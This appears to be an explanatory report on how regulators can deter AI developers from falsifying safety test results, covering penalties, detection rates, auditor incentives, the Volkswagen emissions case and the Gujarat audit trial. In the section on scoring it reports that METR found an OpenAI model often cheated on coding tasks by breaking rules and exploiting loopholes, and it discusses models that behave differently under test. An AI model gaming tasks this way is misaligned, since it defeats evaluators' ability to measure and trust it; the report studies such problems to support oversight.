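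Unlike the previous calculation, this theorem assumes there is no penalty. With a $600 million penalty, a falsifier expects a loss if it has a flag and a gain if it doesn't. Secrecy forces the developer to average the two, so the loss can cancel the gain. If the worst outcome is refusal, a falsifier does no worse than a developer that honestly reports a failure and gets nothing, so there is no loss to offset the gain.

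Kattwinkel and Knoepfle point out that the result changes when money can change hands. They cite Demougin and Garvie (1991), in which the principal gains from a private signal when payments are possible but limited. If payments are unlimited, the principal can often learn the agent's type at almost no cost by making the agent bet on the signal. Good and bad types expect different signals, so their choice of bet reveals which type they are.

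Another exception doesn't involve money. Secrecy can help if a signal that suggests a better type also makes approval less valuable for some other reason. For example, a regulator might learn that a rival's new model is very safe. If both companies use similar methods, this suggests that the developer's model is safe too, but it also makes approving that model less valuable because the public has a good alternative.

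A regulator that can only refuse approval therefore has little reason to hide ordinary safety signals, while one that can impose substantial fines should usually reveal them only after developers have reported. Openness also has benefits that these models don't include. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle contrast Austria's criminal code of 1803, which let a court tell defendants little more than that they were accused, with the modern code, which gives them the right to learn the charges. A developer could reasonably want a similar right so that it can answer a malicious tip.

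### Uncertainty about the regulator's skill

A regulator might also try to conceal how good its checks are. In the worked example, everyone knows that a check catches four false reports in five. *Signaling with Audits* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a tax authority whose effectiveness is uncertain to taxpayers, though they can learn something about it from its audit policy. An ineffective authority can pass for an effective one only in limited circumstances. *Audits as Signals*, a related study, adds that a strong agency may be able to prove its strength, but at a cost.

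Bluffing about how well its checks work could help a new regulator while it hires examiners. If a check caught a false report 40% of the time but developers believed it did so 80% of the time, checking 31.25% of reports would still deter falsification. But one well-publicised failure could expose the bluff, and the regulator would then have to check 62.5% of reports to deter falsification.

### When better detection leads to more lies

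When a regulator becomes better at detecting lies, a developer may respond by lying more, as Min and Ederer (2025) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*.

In a model of *Bayesian persuasion*, a sender chooses how to report the facts before learning them and is bound by that choice. The receiver knows the sender's policy. A lie has some chance of being exposed, but the only penalty is that the receiver learns the truth.

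Suppose that 40 of 120 models are safe and that the regulator approves a model if it is at least as likely to be safe as not. If the regulator has no way to detect lies, the developers' best policy is to report a pass for all 40 safe models and for 40 of the 80 unsafe ones. A model reported as passing is then 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 80 models reported as passing.

Now suppose the regulator detects one lie in five. If developers kept the same policy, it would catch 8 of their 40 false passes, and the remaining passes would be more than 50% likely to be true. Developers can therefore lie more. They report passes for 50 unsafe models, the regulator catches 10, and 40 get through as before. If the regulator detects half of all lies, they report passes for all 80 unsafe models, and 40 still get through. Better detection benefits the regulator only when it catches more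 than half of all lies.

This result depends on the developers in the example being able to bind themselves to lie about only half of the failed models. Once a developer knows that its model has failed, it would like to report a pass, whatever it promised earlier. If every developer did so and there were no lie detection, two-thirds of reported passes would be false and the regulator would reject them all.

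Min and Ederer also study commitments that bind only some of the time. When the regulator detects one lie in five, the result still holds if the commitment binds at least 37.5% of the time. With weaker commitment, better detection can harm the regulator. For example, if the commitment binds one time in three, raising the detection probability from just below 25% to just above it makes the policy of mixing true and false passes possible again, which leaves the regulator worse off.

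A developer is unlikely to commit publicly to falsifying a certain share of its results. More plausibly, it might commit to a test protocol that it publishes in advance and designs to pass some unsafe systems. But a developer that honestly reports the outcome of a lenient test may not know that its system is unsafe, in which case the result isn't falsified. The model is therefore more informative about biased test design than about invented scores.

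A penalty also weakens the result. With a $600 million penalty and a 20% chance of exposure, each additional false pass still earns the developer $40 million on average if the regulator accepts every false pass it doesn't catch. At a 25% chance, an additional false pass earns nothing on average, so the developer has no reason to respond to better detection by lying more.

Vague statements are a more serious problem. Min and Ederer find that detection, however accurate, has no effect on either side's payoff if the sender can say that the state is "either zero or one", which is never a lie. A duty to report specific results therefore matters as much for checks as for penalties.

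The effect also depends on who decides whether to check. *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) considers a sender that can commit to a disclosure policy and a receiver that may be able to learn the truth independently. The policy doesn't change if the receiver learns the truth with a fixed probability, but the sender reveals more if the receiver chooses whether to pay for a check.

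In Yang's example, a shopping platform recommends products that cost 0.6 and whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If customers can't investigate, the platform recommends everything with quality above 0.2, so a recommended product is worth its price on average and customers gain nothing. If customers can pay 0.01 for a 90% chance of learning the true quality, the platform raises its threshold to 0.34 and tells them which products to buy immediately, namely those between 0.50 and 0.92. Customers investigate only the other recommended products, and their average gain rises from zero to about 0.08. The better information discourages some of the investigations that would reduce the platform's sales.

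This is a reason for a regulator to keep some discretion over checks, because a developer that can avoid a check by providing better evidence has an incentive to provide it. But the platform in Yang's model can't break its disclosure policy, so the result is of limited help against a developer that might falsify the evidence too.

### Paying to detect lies without commitment

*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) assumes that neither side can commit in advance. It uses a *cheap talk* model, in which the sender's statements cost nothing and don't bind it. The receiver hears a claim and then decides whether to pay to find out if it is true. Again, the only penalty for lying is the receiver's lower opinion of the sender.

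Suppose a model's true safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants to estimate the score as accurately as possible, and the developer wants the estimate to be high. In one equilibrium, developers whose models score above 0.5 truthfully say so, and developers whose models score below 0.25 falsely make the same claim. Developers in between truthfully report a score between 0.25 and 0.5, and the regulator believes them without checking.

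When a developer makes a high claim, the regulator estimates its score at 0.75 if a check proves the claim true, 0.125 if a check proves it false, and 0.54 if it doesn't check. A middling developer that admits its position gets an estimate of 0.375. If developers care only about the average estimate, checking 40% of high claims makes lying and admitting equally attractive to a middling developer, because lying gives it an average estimate of 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.125, which is also about 0.375. The regulator is willing to check at random because a check is worth exactly the cost assumed in this example.

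Such an equilibrium can't exist if the receiver is too optimistic. At the same cost, it disappears when the average score is above about 0.9. Low-scoring developers lie only if an unchecked claim earns them an estimate above the average. When the average is very high, a claim can earn that estimate only if nearly everyone making it is truthful, and then checking it isn't worthwhile. The regulator that expected only 4% of models to fail had the same problem.

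Sadakane and Tam also find that, in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, the information from checks is worth no more than the checks cost. The receiver's entire gain comes from deterring developers with middling scores from claiming high ones.

For the same price, the receiver does better with a check that reveals only whether a claim is true than with one that reveals the actual score. With the simpler check, a developer with a score of 0.4 that claims 0.8 and gets caught looks as bad as the worst liars. If the check revealed its true score, the developer would lose nothing by exaggerating, so everyone would exaggerate and claims would contain no information. If all scores are equally likely and a check costs 0.01 on the model's scale, the simpler check lowers the combined loss from checks and mistaken estimates by about 13%.

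Despite this result, a safety regulator has good reason to learn how dangerous a model is. It may need the true score to decide whether to restrict or withdraw the model, and a fine can deter exaggeration even when the examiner finds that score. The result is more relevant to a body whose only sanction is to publish a verdict, such as a fact-checking organisation.

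## How accurate a check is and how developers can weaken it

The worked example assumes that a check catches four out of five false reports. The actual rate depends on what the examiner can see and what the developer does to obstruct the check. A check can also wrongly find a true report false, which leads to punishing a developer who did nothing wrong.

### Misses and false alarms

A check works like a statistical test. The examiner assumes at first that the report is true and rejects it if the evidence against it is strong enough. The test misses a false report with probability 1 − *d* and raises a false alarm about a true one with probability *f*. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

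*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) considers a state that has signed an arms control treaty. If false alarms are impossible, the state complies as long as the chance of missing a violation is below a threshold. In the symbols of the worked example, the threshold is *F*/(*b* + *F*), so this is the deterrence condition restated in terms of misses. If false alarms are possible, a state that complies may still be accused. This makes complying worth less, so the inspector has to catch more violations to make it attractive.

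False alarms give an inspector another reason to stop checking once the state complies. The solution is again for the inspector to commit in advance. In Avenhaus's version, it always verifies and credibly announces its false-alarm rate beforehand. The inspector catches more violations if it tolerates more false alarms, and its best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state is willing to comply.

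In the worked example, a developer whose model failed has no such extra reason to lie, because the regulator doesn't check reported failures. Developers whose models passed bear the risk of a false alarm.

### What honest developers lose

Suppose that releasing a model that really passed is also worth $200 million. A false alarm costs its developer that gain and the penalty, *b* + *F*. The chance of this happening is *a·f*, so an honest developer expects to lose *a·f* × (*b* + *F*). If the regulator checks just often enough to deter falsification, *a* equals *b*/(*d*(*b* + *F*)). Substituting this cancels *b* + *F* and leaves an expected loss of

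(*f*/*d*) × *b*.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, that is 0.05/0.8 × $200 million, or $12.5 million. This amount does not depend on the size of the penalty. The table shows why, using a year in which 32 developers truthfully report a pass.

| Penalty *F* | Checking probability | Developers wrongly accused per year | Loss to each | Expected loss per honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 100% | 1.6 | $250 million | $12.5 million |
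| $200 million | 62.5% | 1.0 | $400 million | $12.5 million |
| $600 million | 31.25% | 0.5 | $800 million | $12.5 million |
| $1,800 million | 12.5% | 0.2 | $2,000 million | $12.5 million |

A higher penalty lets the regulator check less often, which concentrates the same total loss on fewer innocent developers. For a given gain from falsifying results, only a more accurate check reduces that total. Whether concentration is bad depends on whether one considers society or the developers. For society, a fine only moves money to the state, whereas keeping a safe model off the market is a real waste, and this happens less when checks are rare. But a wrongful $1.8 billion fine every five years could ruin a company, and risk-averse developers would prefer smaller, more frequent losses.

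False alarms also reduce the reward for making a model safe. A developer deciding whether to pay for better safeguards can expect $187.5 million from a model that passes, instead of $200 million. If the false-alarm rate were 0.4, it could expect only $100 million.

An examiner who demands more evidence before finding a report false is less likely to condemn an honest report but more likely to miss a false one. These three hypothetical standards of proof show this tradeoff when the penalty is $600 million.

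| The examiner finds a report false on | *d* | *f* | Checking probability | Checking cost per honest pass | Expected loss per honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight evidence | 0.95 | 0.20 | 26% | $2.6 million | $42.1 million |
| Moderate evidence | 0.80 | 0.05 | 31% | $3.1 million | $12.5 million |
| Strong evidence | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50% | $5.0 million | $4.0 million |

All three expose a quarter of any false reports, so they deter equally well. Demanding strong evidence costs the regulator an extra $1.9 million per honest pass and saves the developer $8.5 million. A regulator that can commit to frequent checks can therefore demand strong evidence before it accuses a developer. But a check that caught fewer than one false report in four would not deter anyone at this penalty, even if the regulator checked every report.

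The regulator can do better still by having a different examiner repeat every check that finds a report false, and acting only if both agree. If the examiners' mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 0.25% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%. To make up for the lower detection rate, the regulator has to check 39% of passes instead of 31%. The additional checks and the repeat checks together cost about $1 million more per honest pass, but the honest developer's expected loss falls from $12.5 million to $0.8 million. If both examiners use the same faulty scoring software, they will make the same mistake and the second check will help little.

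False alarms also make a regulator that decides case by case more reluctant to check, so more developers falsify their results. If wrongly blocking a safe model costs the public $200 million, each check of a true report costs $10 million in examiners' time and another $10 million in expected harm. Checking a pass is then worthwhile only if at least 9.5% of passes are false, compared with 5% without that harm. When a fifth of models fail, the share of developers of failing models that falsify doubles from 21% to 42%.

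### What the examiner has to see

A regulator that lowers its standard of proof catches more false reports but also accuses more honest developers. To catch more false reports without accusing more honest developers, it needs better evidence, and most of the evidence about an AI model belongs to its developer.

The evidence an examiner needs depends on how the developer falsified the result. If the developer invented a score, there may be no record of the test, so the examiner needs the logs and the company's records of computing use. The examiner can detect selective reporting only with a complete set of runs. If the developer prepared the model for the test, the logs will look perfect, so the examiner needs to test the model in ways the developer didn't expect or read its training data. In all three cases, staff may know what the documents omit, and decision records and interviews may be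 the only evidence of what managers knew.

Examiners can also have different levels of access to the model. At the lowest level, they can only send it questions and receive answers. Brundage and colleagues argue that stronger conclusions require more access, such as to a version without safeguards, which shows the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed, or to the internal weights and activations that determine the model's answers. They want examiners to work in secure environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests, partly so that it can't train its next model to pass them.

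Even an accurate test of one model can also mislead an examiner about the company. Developers keep many versions of a model, some internal or built for particular customers, and the one examined may be the best behaved. Changing a filter or connecting a new tool can make a released model more dangerous than the one the examiner tested, even if the underlying model is identical.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which combine these kinds of access. The table shows what they think each level could detect.

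| Level | Duration | Main access | Could detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's internals, samples of test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Cherry-picked results, practice that departs from policy | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples |
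| 3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, all relevant staff and internal messages, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, material misrepresentations | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

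The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for detecting falsified results. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements. A level 2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it conducted them as described, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect audits at both levels to be better at finding honest errors than fraud. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might be achievable in 2027 with heavy investment.

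They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top levels several million dollars a year. These costs are small compared with the gains from an early release, so the cheapest audit is often a false economy. Suppose a $450,000 audit exposed 10% of falsified results and a $1 million audit exposed 40%. With a $600 million penalty, the cheaper audit couldn't deter falsification even if the regulator ordered it for every report, but the more expensive one could if the regulator ordered it for 62.5% of reports. With a $1.8 billion penalty, either audit could deter falsification, but the regulator would need the cheaper one for every report, at $450,000 each, and the more expensive one for only a quarter of reports, at an average of $250,000 per report. In general, a check that detects falsification twice as often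 is worth up to twice the price, before counting the benefit to honest developers.

A developer might refuse to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a developer refuses without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors do. They also propose that auditors compare the developer's private documents with its public ones and pick logs at random, so that the developer can't choose what the auditors see.

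### When the answer depends on the scoring

Even an examiner with good access may struggle to say whether a result is false. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and a version without guardrails. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also required the right to review and approve METR's post.

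Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR tested GPT-5.6 on over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by breaking the rules or using loopholes, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

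The estimated time horizon then depended on how METR counted the cheating. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, but this removes much of the evidence about long tasks, so the uncertainty range is 13 to 11,400 hours. R&D World quotes METR as saying that none of these numbers is a robust measurement.

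There are reasonable arguments for each method. A customer who wants working software gets nothing from a model that cheats, so 11.3 hours may be a good measure of the model's usefulness. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might consider that figure much too low. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

If a developer honestly reported 11.3 hours and an examiner who counted cheating as success got 270, the examiner would find a twenty-four-fold discrepancy in an honest report. Now suppose the developer calculated all three figures, privately concluded that the lowest was misleading, and published only that one as proof that the model was harmless. The result would be falsified, but an examiner who followed the developer's method would reproduce it exactly. Rerunning the test can't separate the two cases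 because they differ in what the developer believed and left out. To find that out, the examiner needs the developer's internal records.

A regulator can avoid much of this by fixing the scoring rule before the test, or by requiring developers to report the result under every reasonable rule. A developer that departed from the rule without saying so would then be much easier to penalize. But a fixed rule can't anticipate everything. METR's usual rule, for example, produced a number in this case that METR didn't trust.

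### Tests that developers can prepare for

Another weakness of a fixed rule is that developers know what they have to satisfy. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study this for online platforms that recommend content. Software gives each item a harm score between 0 and 1, and the platform passes an audit if the average is at most 0.20. The same harmful message can be worded in several ways that receive very different scores. If one wording scores only 0.10, the platform could show nothing but harmful messages in that wording and still pass.

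Their solution is to group wordings with the same meaning and give each the highest score in its group. In their example, every harmful item then scores at least 0.85. If the average score is no more than 0.20, at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, of what users see can be harmful. This limit isn't very reassuring as a safety standard, but it holds whichever wordings the platform chooses.

The same approach would work for testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The examiner would ask each question in many ways and record the worst answer, so a developer would gain nothing by training the model to refuse only the original wording. Burnat and Davidson limit their guarantee to wordings covered by the published protocol, and tested it on synthetic data. Scoring by the worst answer probably also causes more false alarms, since one odd answer can fail an otherwise safe model.

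A regulator can also change how test scores lead to approval. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study which test is best when the tested party can secretly falsify what goes into it. Larger falsifications place a greater burden on that party, which may include technical work, expected fines and damage to reputation. The regulator chooses the test in advance and wants to approve only parties that meet its real standard.

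Suppose a model's true safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10, and the regulator wants to approve models that score 0 or more. Approval is worth $200 million to the developer, and each point of falsification costs $12.5 million. If the pass mark is 0, even the developer of the worst model profits by spending $125 million to reach it, so every unsafe model passes and the regulator learns nothing from the test.

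Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the regulator should set the pass mark, which they call the operational standard, above its real standard. At this cost of falsification, the best mark is the highest possible, +10. If the regulator relied on this mark alone, any developer with a score above −6 could still reach it for less than $200 million, so 60% of unsafe models would pass. The regulator therefore also gives models below the mark some chance of approval, just large enough that developers gain nothing by falsifying.

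| True score | Cost of falsifying up to +10 | Chance of approval without falsifying |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 0 | $125 million | 37.5% |
| −2 | $150 million | 25% |
| −4 | $175 million | 12.5% |
| −6 or lower | $200 million or more | 0% |

Unsafe developers now have no reason to falsify, and the regulator approves about 11% of their models on average. Safe models that score below +10 get a chance of approval on the same terms. For example, a model that scores +5 has a 69% chance of approval without falsification, or its developer can spend $62.5 million on falsifying the score to guarantee approval. The developer does equally well either way, so it is assumed to falsify, as the regulator wants. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test always relies on it.

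This advice is awkward for a regulator that punishes falsification. It makes more sense if falsification includes expensive preparation for a test, such as coaching pupils for an exam, one of the paper's examples. The model also leaves out any wider damage done when honest companies routinely distort their results.

If the cost of falsification rose to $20 million per point, the regulator could keep the mark at +10 and reject every unsafe model, because reaching the mark from below 0 would cost more than approval is worth. At $40 million per point, it could do the same with a mark of +5, and safe developers would have a smaller gap to close. A high chance of exposure and substantial penalties raise this cost, so they let the regulator use a simpler and less lenient test. If the cost is very low, the regulator may have to reject some safe models to avoid approving the most unsafe ones.

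Perez-Richet and Skreta then add technology that reveals how much the developer has falsified. The regulator can respond by trusting a good result less, so that a score that would normally earn approval no longer does. This discourages falsification even without a fine, but the test must report more than pass or fail so that the regulator can partly discount a good result. Detection helps most when falsifying takes little money or effort. If it takes none, the test provides useful information only when the regulator can detect falsification.

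### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product designed to behave differently when tested. Their software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

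The system of checks was much like the one for AI models. According to an EPA explanation quoted by Perez-Richet and Skreta, manufacturers do most of the testing at their own facilities, and the agency audits their data and tests some vehicles itself. Repeating the official test more often would have changed nothing, since the cars passed it each time. The detection rate, as defined in the worked example, was close to zero, and frequent checks can't make up for that. If a check caught one false report in a hundred, the regulator would have to threaten a penalty of 99 times the gain, or $19.8 billion, even if it checked every report.

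Years of official testing had missed the fraud. It came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. Their results, published in 2014, showed that two Volkswagens exceeded the limit many times over, whereas a BMW mostly stayed within it.

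It still took more than a year to establish the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to adjust their software, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Refusing approval was effective because it put new sales at risk immediately and didn't require the regulators to prove that anyone had lied.

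In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed in 2016 to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. US courts also sent two employees to prison.

The law had all along allowed civil fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars in the EPA's first accusation. That threat didn't deter Volkswagen, perhaps because those responsible thought they were very unlikely to be caught. The case fits the deterrence condition, but it can't show that penalties don't work, since nobody hears about the manufacturers that considered cheating and decided against it. The penalties also didn't undo the pollution that the cars had already emitted.

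The AI equivalent of testing a car on the road is testing the released model in conditions that neither the developer nor the model can distinguish from ordinary use. Confirming that the auditor has the same model as the customers isn't enough, because the Volkswagens that passed in the laboratory were the same cars that people drove. AI regulators also have a harder task than car regulators. Anyone with the right instrument can measure nitrogen oxides, and the law sets a limit on them, but a dangerous capability may appear only in response to rare requests that the examiner has to think of.

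### Developers that adapt to being checked

Developers can respond to checks by making themselves harder to examine. Heyes, in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, studies a firm that divides its spending between preventing pollution and making violations harder to find. His examples include model areas built to impress inspectors, and land bought around a plant so that inspectors have to measure from further away. A chemical company also fought the EPA in court over the agency's use of aerial photography.

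Heyes finds that more frequent inspections, like higher penalties, can increase a firm's spending on concealment, and may increase pollution if the firm also spends less on prevention. In his model, more thorough inspections always lead to more prevention. They make concealment less effective, so the firm spends less on it. This result depends on the assumption that a more thorough inspector is harder to thwart, which is plausible for most kinds of concealment but perhaps not for destroyed documents.

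Suppose a developer can pay $50 million for concealment that halves the detection rate of an ordinary check, from 0.8 to 0.4. With a $600 million penalty and a 31.25% chance of a check, the developer would earn $50 million on average by falsifying and concealing. The regulator could restore deterrence by checking 47% of passes, at an average cost of $4.7 million per pass. It could instead use a more thorough check that costs $15 million and catches 95% of false reports, or 85% if the developer conceals. Checking 26.3% of passes this way would cost less, an average of $3.9 million per pass, and a developer that falsified and concealed would lose $29 million on average.

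Heyes also warns against judging a new policy too early. A firm can take more care immediately but may need years to replace its equipment with something harder to inspect. More frequent inspections may therefore look successful until firms make that change, while more thorough ones may look disappointing at first. AI developers replace their systems faster than chemical companies replace their plants, so the delay is probably shorter. AI developers also decide what records to keep, so a regulator that wants to keep thorough checks possible needs to require those records before it suspects anything.

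A developer can also adapt after getting caught. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes a firm that faces limited sanctions. After the regulator catches and sanctions the firm, it can pay to redesign its harmful conduct, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. Depending on the costs, the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

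A moderate improvement in monitoring may not reduce harm, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a violation earns a firm $10 million a month until the regulator finds it, and the sanction and the redesign that follows together cost $60 million. If detection takes 12 months, the firm makes $60 million per round and always starts again. If better monitoring cuts detection to 8 months, the firm still makes $20 million per round. The regulator now handles three cases every two years instead of two, and the harm continues without a break. Redesigning stops being worthwhile only when detection takes less than six months. Jin and colleagues find a similar threshold for investment in AI monitoring, below which more monitoring may add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. If firms can use AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises.

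This model would fit a developer that finds a subtler way to pass the next test each time it is caught. The regulator could break the cycle by refusing approval for a period after the developer is caught, which would make further attempts more expensive. The model fits less well if being caught also damages the developer's reputation with customers and investors, because the total penalty is then larger than the one set by law.

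Jin and colleagues point out that false alarms are especially harmful when people have to review the cases that software flags. Suppose software screens 1,000 test records, of which 10 are false. It flags 8 of those and 5% of the true ones, or about 58 records in total, but the examiners have time to review only 29. They will find about 4 of the false records. If the software flagged all 10, the examiners would still find only about 5, because they would spend most of their time on false alarms. If it still flagged 8 but only 2% of the true records, they could review every flagged record and would find all 8.

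## Who carries out the checks and how they are paid

A check deters falsification only if the examiner reports what it finds. Regulators often leave checks to third-party auditors, and in many industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that depends on developers for work has a reason to report less than it found, or to avoid looking closely.

### What a silent auditor costs

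If an auditor suppresses a share *s* of the falsifications it discovers, the effective detection rate is *d*(1 − *s*). Suppressing half of them lowers the rate in the worked example from 0.8 to 0.4. With a $600 million penalty, the regulator then has to check 62.5% of reports instead of 31.25% to deter falsification, and the expected cost per report doubles to $6.25 million. If the auditor suppresses more than about 69% of its findings, falsifying is profitable even when the regulator has every report checked.

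A higher penalty would offset this, but it would also make the auditor's silence worth more to the developer. If an auditor finds a falsification and reports it, the developer loses *b* + *F*, which is $800 million with a $600 million penalty and $2 billion with a $1.8 billion penalty. By comparison, even the most thorough audits cost only a few million dollars a year. Bribery is a crime and may be hard to hide, but a developer may not need to bribe an auditor who hopes for another contract.

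An auditor that demands a large bribe deters falsification better than one that stays quiet to keep a client. If the auditor could extract the full $800 million for its silence, a falsifier would lose as much as if the auditor had been honest. If the auditor and the falsifier settled on $400 million, the regulator would have to check 62.5% of reports, as it would with an auditor that suppressed half its findings. An auditor that stays quiet to keep a $1 million contract provides almost no deterrence. In all three cases the false report gets through, so the check no longer prevents any harm.

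Bizzotto and De Chiara (2022), in *Frequent Audits and Honest Audits*, study a regulator that hires an auditor who can collude with the firm. The regulator must pay the auditor enough to keep audits honest, and more frequent audits require more pay, so a limited budget forces a trade-off between frequency and honesty. They find that a regulator with more money shouldn't always audit more often, and that tolerating collusion can encourage firms to invest in compliance beforehand, perhaps because paying an auditor to stay silent is expensive. That benefit is a weak reason to tolerate collusion where a single false report could do great harm.

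In the worked example, the regulator should be willing to pay up to $20 million for a check by an honest auditor if the alternative is a $10 million check by an auditor that suppresses half its findings.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

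Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

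The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. These colleges could never audit the plants themselves.
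- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The results were clearest for airborne particles. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely complies attracts less attention than one with very low readings. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that band.

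The next table covers all pollutants and uses approximate shares derived from the trial's estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 65% | 14% |

The reform therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row only approximates *s*, because it is a net figure and pollution varies from day to day. If AI auditors behaved like those in Gujarat, the effective detection rate in the worked example would be 0.28 under the old system and 0.69 under the reformed one. With a $600 million penalty, the regulator would have to check 89% of reports under the old system and 36% under the reformed one.

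Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked by attracting auditors who were more honest. It also counts against the view, cited by Duflo and colleagues from psychology, that auditors close to their clients can't be impartial.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most. This comparison leaves out plants that were also in a separate trial of more frequent inspections. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten during the year before the trial, so plants had reason to fear an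 honest report. Better auditing might have achieved much less if the regulator had usually ignored violations.

### Four changes tested as one

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that pay for accuracy improved reporting in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

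They argue that the parts depend on one another. With higher pay alone, an auditor could still accept a side payment from the plant. Repeat measurements alone would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. A study they cite supports the first point. It found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

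A government that copied only one part of the reform, such as paying AI auditors from a central fund, therefore couldn't count on a reduction close to 80%. It would be safer to adopt the whole package and then experiment with dropping parts.

A discrepancy between an audit and a repeat test is easier to interpret for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions change between tests and a stored model doesn't. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and standard ways of measuring each pollutant, which AI regulators may lack. If only a handful of auditors can examine a frontier model, random assignment will keep sending them back to the same few developers, and they will have reason to stay on good terms with those developers.

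### Why bounties stop working

A regulator could instead pay auditors for each falsification they expose. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains why this may fail. It models a *regulatory market*, which Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. In such a market, the government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets.

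Each private regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. In the main example, a high-quality regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies and a low-quality one catches none, but high quality costs one unit more. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and the important ones do so only if their regulator is high-quality.

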